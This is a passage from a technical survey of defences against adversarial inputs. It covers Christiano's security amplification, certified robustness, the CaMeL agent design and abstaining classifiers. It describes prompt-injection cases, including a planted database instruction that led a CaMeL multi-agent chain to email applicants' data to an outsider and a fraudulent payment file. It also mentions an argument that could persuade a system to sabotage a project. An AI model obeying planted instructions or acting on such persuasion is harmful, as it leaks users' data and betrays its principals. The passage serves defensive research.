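Voting doesn't help if every copy fails on the same input. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses himself as an example: if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage a project, it would also persuade ten copies of him. Voting can even raise the failure rate. If each copy independently fails on an input 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time. An attacker looks for inputs like these, so the copies need to see different things.

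### Giving each copy a small part of the input

Christiano does this with meta-execution. Each copy gets a short message instead of the whole input. Placeholders in the message stand for everything else, and the copy can ask other copies about them. To find out whether an event caused the Great Depression, for example, one copy might receive only "When did [a] happen?" It can pass the placeholder on to another copy without knowing what the event was or why anyone is asking.

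He tried the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In each case, the group had to become more secure without finding the weakness, because the defender may be less capable than the attacker.

The simplest weakness is a phrase that makes a system fail whenever it sees it, such as "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of the system receives "the sentence with list of words [x]" and asks other copies about the individual words. Together they work out the meaning without any single copy reading the whole phrase.

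A copy might still write the phrase by accident in a message to another copy. To make this hard for an attacker to arrange, the copies can vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the group will probably produce one unusual phrase despite the randomness, which is much harder than typing it. This doesn't help if the phrase is common, such as "one more", but Christiano thought that in that case the original system was too insecure to be a fair starting point.

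Splitting up the words doesn't protect against an argument that convinces people when it shouldn't, because someone still has to judge the reasoning. Christiano proposes splitting up the reasoning too, so that one copy answers "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without seeing what the letters stand for. Another copy then reviews the record of these steps and judges whether they should have convinced anyone. If a step was misleading, a further round can break it down in the same way.

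An argument could survive all of this by convincing the system, then convincing it that it was right to be convinced, and so on at every level. However many more rounds were run, attacking the system would take no more effort than finding such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that an argument with this much support would count as a weakness. But the system's developers would surely count it as one if its conclusion were false and led the system to do harm.

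The third weakness is faulty intuition. People sometimes react to a question in a way they can't explain or break down, and that reaction can be wrong. For example, a thought experiment about torture in a simulated world might make somebody panic and answer irrationally. The group can ask the question in many versions with the details changed at random, look for general reasons to distrust that kind of reaction, and treat the answer as one piece of evidence among others. This should work when the fault depends on particular details, but not when the intuition is wrong in every version, because the answers will then agree and look trustworthy.

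### How fast an attack gets harder

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which a system behaves badly, and he wants each round to multiply that difficulty. If an attacker needs 1,000 tries to break the first system and each round multiplies that number by 10, the attacker needs a billion tries after six rounds. If each round only adds 1,000 tries, the total is 7,000, which any determined attacker could make.

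To argue that splitting could have this effect, he tried to define how complex an attack is. Imagine a careful person who produces questions by some random process, and let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability of getting question $Q$. Its complexity is $k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q)$, so rarer questions are more complex. Half of the time, the process picks a random question and then outputs one of the $N$ smaller questions that would come up in answering it. A smaller question $Q'$ that could have come from any of the questions $Q_1,Q_2,\ldots$ then satisfies

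$$\mu(Q')\ge\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i)$$

If the original question contributes less than $1/(2N)$ of the sum, $Q'$ is more probable than the original and therefore simpler. With $N=16$, the threshold is 1/32, so each part has to leave out about five bits of information, enough that a copy reading it couldn't guess the whole question. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this requirement because it could have come from thousands of questions.

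If every complex question breaks down into simpler ones in this way, and the simplest ones are all safe, an attack on the group has to be more complex than any attack that would work on one copy. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that $10^8$ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he would not rely on this for $10^{30}$. Ten people working full time could check about two million questions a year, and he guessed that deliberately searching for attacks would be 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling. These are guesses about people, and he was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one.

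Splitting also makes the system lose some of its abilities. Somebody who has learned French from experience can translate a sentence but can't explain how in small steps. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped the group could relearn such skills from outside sources, which would carry some risk.

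### When every part behaves well and the whole fails

In 2018, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best criticism of his wider plan and published the results in *Prize for probable problems*. Wei Dai received the largest share for arguing that a system might not be able to learn from small pieces to be reliably helpful and keep its user in control.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. A group of copies that can pass messages and follow instructions can in principle run any computer program, so an attacker might hide a program in the input and have the group run it, with each copy handling a piece that looks harmless. Langlois compared this to an attack on ordinary software that strings together fragments of the target's own code. The attack seems hard to rule out, since a group flexible enough to answer general questions is probably flexible enough to run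 programs.

Meta-execution deliberately limits what each copy sees, and William Saunders added that this may make it harder for the group to notice an attack. Anthropic's separate question and answer filters later had a similar weakness, and a filter that read both together reduced it.

The group can also go wrong without an attacker. One copy might work out what the user wants, and others might then look for the action that best achieves it. Each step is reasonable, but if the first copy is slightly wrong about what the user wants, the others may find the most effective way to pursue the wrong goal. Christiano acknowledged that people using the method would need to understand this danger, because common sense alone wouldn't prevent it.

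A single wrong answer can also spoil the result. In *Handling adversarial errors*, published on the website Arbital, Christiano described a system that answers whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even. To check it, the trainer splits the range in half, asks about each half, and tests whether the answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until only one number is left. If the system wrongly counts 1 as prime but makes no other mistake, its answer for the full range is wrong, but all its answers are consistent. A check reveals the mistake only if it ends at the number 1, which has a one in 8,000 chance of happening. He concluded that a safe design should tolerate a few errors even if they come at the worst possible moment.

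Christiano later added a note to his proposal. He still found the general approach to security amplification plausible, but said it was now clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

Even a version that worked would remove only the weaknesses that a system inherits from people. Each round ends by training a new network, which can introduce new faults, and the network may not be able to represent a fully secure way of behaving. Christiano said that these problems would need separate solutions. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is an example of a weakness not inherited from people, because KataGo learned from self-play, without a human judge.

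## Defences that come with a proof for a stated set of inputs

A certificate is a proof that a network's output is correct for every input in a stated set. A search for failing inputs can miss one, as can a judge who inspects the network's workings. The set is usually infinite, so a program cannot test each input separately. Instead, it calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the set, then checks that every output within those bounds is correct.

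### Carrying intervals through a network

The simplest way to calculate such limits is interval bound propagation, or IBP. For example, suppose a neuron computes $x_1-x_2+0.3$ and an attacker may set each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is lowest when $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0.6$, which gives 0.1, and highest when the values are reversed, which gives 0.5. These two calculations prove that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

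For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the rule in terms of each interval's centre $\mu$ and radius $r$:

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

In the example, the centre is $0.5-0.5+0.3=0.3$ and the radius is $0.1+0.1=0.2$. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program can apply it to both ends of the interval. The resulting intervals become the inputs to the next layer. If, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

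Intervals tend to get looser from layer to layer because they don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose the first neuron outputs $a$, and a second neuron computes $b=x_1-x_2+0.2$ from the same inputs. If the next layer subtracts $b$ from $a$, the result is always 0.1. But the interval for $a$ is 0.1 to 0.5 and the interval for $b$ is 0 to 0.4, so the computed interval for the difference is −0.3 to 0.5. These bounds are sound, meaning that the true value never falls outside them, but they are too loose to prove that the result is positive.

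Stronger methods describe each value by linear formulas in the inputs, so that $x_1-x_2$ cancels in the subtraction. If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the problem in two, for example by whether a certain neuron's output is zero, and bounds each half separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this kind again did best in the field's annual contest. Splitting can eventually settle any case, but the number of pieces may double with each split. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

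### Training networks that are easier to verify

Adversarial training reduces the loss only on the worst input that its search finds. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the true worst case:

$$\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\le L_{\text{ver}}$$

The program computes $L_{\text{ver}}$ from the worst scores that the intervals allow. If it is small, the true worst-case loss must be small too.

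The bounds are loose for most networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that a network can adapt during training so that the bounds become tight. Suppose the next layer in the example computes $a+vb$, with $v=-1$ at first. The lower bound is $0.1+0.4v=-0.3$, because it uses the highest value of $b$ when $v$ is negative. Training on this bound pushes $v$ towards zero. When $v$ reaches −0.2, the lower bound is 0.02, which proves that the output is positive. The true minimum stays at 0.1, so the gap between it and the bound shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08.

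This kind of training discourages calculations in which large values cancel. Some of those calculations are probably useful on ordinary inputs, which would help explain why certified networks are less accurate.

Trainers usually start with narrow intervals and widen them gradually, because training is unstable otherwise. The best recent methods also use the attacker's search. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

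$$\alpha L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on an input found by projected gradient descent. Another, SABR, propagates intervals only for a small region around that input. Its training loss is no longer a true upper bound, but a separate verifier checks the finished network, so the final certificates are still valid.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained with MTL-IBP. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

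| Images | Limit on each colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a limit of 8/255, the certified accuracy is less than half the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained network scored under attack, although no new attack within the limit can lower the certified accuracy. The certified network also misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images, while the best adversarially trained networks misclassify fewer than 10%. Few users would accept the higher error rate for a guarantee that covers only faint changes.

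Progress at the 8/255 limit has stalled. Kaulen and colleagues retuned four training methods and found that plain interval training, which dates from 2018, was still among the best. They also found that published results overstate how well the methods work, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Every method did worse when the team chose settings using separate images.

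### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on a network's internal values, so it works with networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the method its standard form. The method makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

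Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the majority answer with probability $p$. The majority then stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9, the radius is $0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$. The same formula holds with more classes whenever $p$ is above one half.

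The formula comes from the worst case, the network whose vote an attacker could change most easily. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the vote shifts fastest if the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction the cloud moves. If 90% of the cloud is on one side of such a boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the cloud has to move 0.64 before the vote is tied. For a boundary of any other shape, it has to move at least as far.

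Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images from the ImageNet collection took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 3.8 times the noise level. Newer methods need less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times faster.

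A radius of 0.64 is also small. If the attacker may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees protection only up to about 2.9/255 per value, and for a larger photograph with 150,528 values, only up to 0.4/255. Smoothing is still one of the two leading approaches when changes are measured by straight-line distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The other builds networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

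Smoothing works only if the classifier labels noisy images consistently, which most classifiers don't do without special training. Developers can train the classifier on noisy images or put an image generator in front of it to remove the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that a generator that cleans an image in one step often estimates the noise wrongly and leaves the image distorted. So they searched for the noise most likely to make the classifier err and trained the classifier on the cleaned images. This is adversarial training, used here to enlarge the region that a proof can cover.

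### How large a network a verifier can handle

The largest network in the 2026 verification contest had 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it covered changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of modern language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the contest allowed changes of just 1/255.

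Verifying text is harder still. One set of problems in the contest uses sentences put to medical chatbots. A separate model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof covers a box containing the numbers for a sentence and a set of its rewordings. An attacker's new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

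*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analysed GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It certified the next token in 40% of 50 samples when the numbers representing the text could change by 0.002. Those certificates rely on a safety factor the researchers chose by testing. A smaller factor would have certified 54%, but it allowed some errors. A larger one removed all the errors they could detect, which is good evidence but not a proof.

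Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect or unsupported answer. The second-placed tool, which a developer had AI write, gave none, while the fourth-placed tool solved 2,637 problems and gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers also calculate with exact numbers, whereas computers round them, so a proof may not hold for a network whose output is extremely close to a boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

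### Agents whose actions ordinary code limits

Certificates for images cover small perturbations, but an instruction planted in an email can take any form. CaMeL, published in 2025, is a design for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and calendars. It assumes that a planted instruction may fool a model, and it limits the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle behind CaMeL and several simpler designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could do damage.

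CaMeL combines two language models with an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs programs. Suppose a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe:

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the calendar, and writes a short program to fetch the schedule, format it and email it to John.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the calendar's contents in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
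3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, formats the text.
4. The interpreter tracks where every value came from. Before it sends the email, it checks the text and the recipient against security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who may not read it.

An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a recipient or any new step, such as a second email, however an attacker words it, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the calendar. The instruction can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs and change the body of the email to John.

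This guarantee holds for arbitrary inputs and comes from the interpreter rather than from training, so the models inside can be as easy to fool as before. It covers only actions, so it does not ensure that the schedule John receives is accurate. It also does not stop a user from asking for forbidden help, because CaMeL trusts the user's request.

Such a guarantee can fail when one protected system passes data to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent had followed its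 own rules. The team fixed this by making agents pass untrusted data to each other through a separate channel. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

The protection also makes agents less useful. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL without any security policies reduced agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on a set of banking tasks, to 18 out of 48 attempts.

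Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL has no full proof of its security. They describe ways for secret information to leak past its tracking, for example through a step that a program skips. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, in which CaMeL's programs are written, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Garby and colleagues built such a language, along with an interpreter whose security theorems a computer has checked. Every value has a label that shows whether it is secret or untrusted, and every step of a program passes the labels on. One theorem is, roughly, that a program's public results cannot depend on its secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Some useful tasks require acting on untrusted data, so a program may explicitly mark a value as trusted, which is called endorsement. An agent built this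 way was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### The specification problem

Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which a user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Blocking all endorsement stops the attack but also prevents the agent from paying genuine bills. To tell genuine requests from fraudulent ones, the agent would have to judge whether a request was suspicious, and nobody has a formal rule for that.

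The main objection to relying on proofs is that a proof shows that a system meets a specification, and nobody can write one for "harmful" or "wrong" that covers every input. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), who build verifiers for language models, agree in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". Image certificates avoid the problem in the same way as adversarial training, by applying a person's label for one image to every nearby image, so they can't cover an image unlike any that a person has labelled.

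Researchers who favour verified systems can reply that many important requirements are easy to write down. One long-standing set of verification problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, and the designers wrote ten precise requirements for their advice. Another set concerns safety checks for control systems with two to six inputs. For these systems, the verifier must prove that the requirements hold in every state within the operating limits, not just near known examples. If the proof succeeds and the requirements are right, the defence is complete within those limits, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

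Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for limited tasks. The rule "never email this file to an outsider" is easy to specify, unlike "never send a harmful email". This approach suits a company that wants an assistant for invoices, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that has to answer any question, because the text itself may be harmful.

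A verifier for a chatbot can use an automated judge as the specification. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier takes one request and explores the model's possible replies as a tree, starting with the most probable, and the judge marks each complete reply as acceptable or not. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 10%, the chance of an acceptable reply is between 70% and 90%. This works on models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than other verifiers can handle, but each proof covers only one request. Sampling requests from a chosen source can extend this to a statistical guarantee for that source, but an attacker can use requests from elsewhere.

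The proof's value also depends on the judge's accuracy, and automated judges such as FAR.AI's miss some successful attacks. An attacker could look for harmful replies that the judge accepts.

Christiano has suggested using a slow, careful model of a human overseer as the specification. It would be too slow for everyday use, but developers could prove that a faster system never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic. The slow model would have to be reliable on every input, but that may be easier to achieve than making the faster system reliable directly. One critic objected that a proof might need far more queries to the slow model than training does, especially in a complex environment. Christiano replied that the extra work might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the system's main task is hard to learn.

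Resistance to small image changes is evidently not an easy property in this sense, since networks trained for it lose so much accuracy. Avoiding catastrophe might be easier, because a system can always avoid causing one by doing nothing. But the verifier would still have to handle networks thousands of times larger than it handles now, and somebody would have to show that no input makes the slow model itself judge wrongly.

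## Learning to decline inputs that cannot be judged safely

Certificates can't cover a picture unlike any that a person has labelled, but a system could abstain, or decline to answer, when it receives one. Classifiers that can abstain are called selective classifiers, and they date back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier abstains because it can't judge the input reliably, whereas a chatbot refuses a forbidden request because it judges the request harmful.

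### The repeated error

If a classifier must always answer, an attacker who finds one error can repeat it indefinitely, and correcting each error as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every number above some unknown cut-off. The attacker sends a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". Either answer could be right, so the classifier has to guess. Once it learns the right answer, the attacker picks another number from the gap that remains. Yu and Blanchard (2026) note in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that even this simple kind of rule can't be learned with a limited number of mistakes when an attacker chooses the inputs.

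The option to abstain isn't enough by itself. A typical selective classifier computes a confidence score for each input and answers if the score is above a threshold. This fixes in advance which inputs it will accept, so an attacker only needs to find one that it accepts and gets wrong. Confidence scores are also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers on shifted data, including cancer images from a hospital system absent from training, and found that they became "over-confidently wrong". *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports better confidence scores for shifted images and text, but those inputs were not chosen to defeat the score.

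An attacker who repeats an error leaves evidence, because thousands of similar inputs arrive in a region where the training data had none. A defender can see this only by examining many inputs together. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first guarantees for completely arbitrary inputs by letting the learner abstain and examine the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs.

### Learning an interval

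In the simplest example, a rule answers "yes" for numbers between two unknown endpoints and "no" for all others. The learner has 20,000 labelled training numbers and must classify a batch of 20,000 new ones, any of which an attacker may have chosen.

The task is easy if some training numbers are labeled "yes". Every number between the lowest and highest "yes" must also be a "yes", and the interval's endpoints lie in the gaps between those two numbers and the nearest "no" on each side. The learner abstains in those two gaps and makes no errors elsewhere.

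The problem is harder when every training number is a "no". The interval must then fit inside one of the roughly 20,000 gaps between neighbouring training numbers, but the learner can't tell which. If it answers "no" everywhere, the attacker can put the whole batch inside the interval and make every answer wrong. Abstaining in every gap prevents these errors but makes the classifier useless.

The learner can use the batch to limit its errors. It abstains in any gap that contains more than 140 test numbers and answers "no" in the rest. All its errors must be in the one gap that holds the interval, so it makes at most 140 of them, or 0.7% of the batch. With 20,000 numbers, the attacker can push at most 141 gaps over the limit. An average gap contains one in 20,000 ordinary inputs, so abstaining in 141 gaps means declining about 0.7% of ordinary inputs, or several times that if the attacker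 picks the widest gaps.

Changing the limit of 140 reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. With a limit of 20, the learner makes at most 20 errors, but the attacker can close 952 gaps.

### The two conditions of PQ learning

PQ learning generalises this example. $P$ is the distribution of the training inputs and $Q$ is the distribution of the test inputs, which may be anything. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it is willing to answer. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, the learner must satisfy

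$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]+\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\le\epsilon$$

with high probability. Here $\epsilon$ is an allowed failure rate, not a limit on the size of a perturbation. The first term is the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and the second is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Always abstaining makes the first term zero and the second 100%.

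The first term counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones. A classifier that rejects 99% of a hostile batch and errs on half of the rest has an error rate of 0.5% by this definition, although its answers are no better than coin flips. The guarantee therefore limits the total harm from errors but doesn't make each answer trustworthy.

The definition sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the classifier can reject, because it may have to reject them all if they are all strange. But the rejection rate on $Q$ can't exceed the rate on $P$ by more than the share of inputs that would have to change to turn $P$ into $Q$. If an attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the classifier rejects at most about 30% plus $\epsilon$.

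### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class $C$. The difficulty of learning depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of points that rules in $C$ can label in every possible way. For intervals, $d=2$, because an interval can include both, either one or neither of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

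With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ from $C$ that fits all the training labels.
2. Search $C$ for a rival classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
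4. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on whatever remains.

The search in step 2 is an ordinary training problem. The program labels each accepted test input with the opposite of $h$'s answer. It labels the training examples with $h$'s own answers and includes each of them $n+1$ times, so that one disagreement on a training example outweighs any gain on the test inputs. It then finds the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset. In the interval example with only "no" labels, $h$ can answer "no" everywhere. The search then finds an interval covering the gap that contains the most test inputs, so Rejectron rejects the inputs in that gap first.

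The algorithm makes few errors because the true rule $f$ is one of the possible rivals. It belongs to $C$ and agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all those inputs, and the search would find a rival that disagrees with $h$ at least as much. The algorithm therefore can't stop until the share of errors is at most $\epsilon$. The defender doesn't need to know which inputs are hostile or what $f$ is.

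It also rejects few ordinary inputs. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The final set $S$ depends on at most that many rivals from a simple class, and it contains every training example. A set this simple is unlikely to include all $n$ training examples and still leave out many new inputs from the same source. The rejection rate is at most about $d/(n\epsilon)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting this equal to the error rate $\epsilon$ gives

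$$\epsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For intervals with 20,000 examples, this is about 1%. Without an attacker, ordinary learning achieves about $d/n$, or 0.01%. The number of extra examples needed for protection also grows as the target rate falls, because halving the rate takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. With the constants and logarithm included, the theorem guarantees at most about 5.6% errors and 5.6% false rejections in this example, at 99% confidence.

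No algorithm can do much better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there is a class on which any learner's combined rate of errors and false rejections is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. They also prove a second lower bound, which shows that the test batch must be large too, so a defender with millions of training examples but only 100 test inputs can't get the full benefit of the training data.

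### An attacker with unlimited computing power

The same bound holds in a harsher setting. After the learner trains $h$, an attacker receives a batch of ordinary test inputs and can replace any number of them with any inputs. The attacker knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier and the defender's code, and has unlimited computing power. Rejectron then decides which inputs to reject. Because Rejectron is deterministic, the attacker can work out in advance what it will reject in any batch.

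With high probability over the draw of ordinary inputs, every batch the attacker could construct leads to at most $\epsilon$ errors and $\epsilon$ false rejections. The same bound holds if the attacker adds correctly labelled training examples. The guarantee covers perturbations of any size, unlike image certificates, and it holds without the assumption, used in cryptographic arguments, that some problem is hard to compute.

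Declining inputs that can't be judged safely isn't a complete defence. An error rate of 1% in a batch of 20,000 allows 200 failures, and the attacker can choose which failures to aim for.

### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on images of eight lower-case letters. They trained classifiers on 7,000 examples of each letter, then built two test sets, each half ordinary and half unusual. The unusual half was capital letters in one set, and in the other, hostile set it was one misclassified image of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a single pixel slightly altered.

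The full algorithm searches for rivals repeatedly, while the simplified one trains a single classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects any input that this classifier clearly identifies as a test input. The simplified algorithm doesn't use the training labels, so it works with any letter classifier. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets.

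The team compared it with SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that considers each input separately. SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.81% on the capitals, and it rejected almost nothing else beyond its usual share of ordinary letters. Its error rate on the hostile set was 76.78% because it accepted the repeated mistakes, as would any method that decides which inputs to accept before seeing the batch.

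The experiment shows that repetition defeats a good conventional method, but it is a weak test of the defence. The attacker did not try to hide the repeated images, and a batch with 3,000 almost identical letters is easy to recognise. The simplified algorithm also lacks the theorem's guarantee. An attacker could place a cluster of inputs where a simple classifier can't separate them from the training data, which is why the full algorithm searches for rivals.

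Later researchers used the idea to detect unfamiliar data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains a group of classifiers to agree with a deployed model on its training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If they can disagree a lot, the training data doesn't determine the answers on the new data, and the model's predictions there may be unreliable.

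### Rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best classifier in $C$ for any set of labels. For many simple classes, no known method can do this efficiently in every case. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed a task that looks easier, called TDS learning. The learner either accepts the whole test set or rejects it. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, it must accept with high probability.

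One method rejects the entire test set unless each input coordinate, and each product of a few coordinates, has about the same average there as in training. This gives efficient algorithms for several classes of functions when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. But an attacker who adds enough strange inputs can make the learner reject the whole set, including other users' inputs.

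Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that deciding whether to reject a whole set of inputs is about as hard as deciding about each input, even though it looks much easier. With no assumptions about the training distribution, any efficient TDS learner, which accepts or rejects the whole set, can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which decides about each input.

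The construction starts by running the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier is good enough to use on every input. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and test distributions. To locate the difference, we can start with a batch of $m$ training inputs, which the learner accepts, and replace them one at a time with test inputs until it rejects. At some step, a single replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by order $1/m$. This drop provides a weak test of whether a single input came from the training or test distribution.

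The construction combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs. It can give any answer where test inputs are very rare, since errors there hardly matter. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier.

A halfspace is a rule that classifies as "yes" every input on one side of a flat boundary, like the linear classifier used earlier to explain adversarial training. Ordinary learning of halfspaces is easy, but *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) had already shown that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, in which the learner must almost completely avoid one kind of error, such as false positives. Efficient reliable learning of halfspaces would require solving problems in learning theory that were still open in May 2026 and that most researchers believe have no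 efficient solution. The new equivalence means that rejecting whole test sets doesn't avoid this difficulty, even if every training input is some distance from the boundary. The general guarantee therefore needs few examples but may need an impractical amount of computation, even for very simple rules.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows a related limit on detecting attacks. For any learnable classification task, there is either a defence that answers correctly or reveals the attack, or a single attack that works on every defender with much less computing power than the attacker. In the second case, those defenders flag the hostile inputs about as often as natural ones. This is compatible with Rejectron's resistance to unlimited attackers, because Rejectron assumes a perfect search that a defender with limited computing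 power may be unable to run.

### Ways around the hardness results

The hardness results assume that the learner receives only randomly drawn examples. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for halfspaces that works if the learner can ask, before it sees the test inputs, for the label of any point it chooses.

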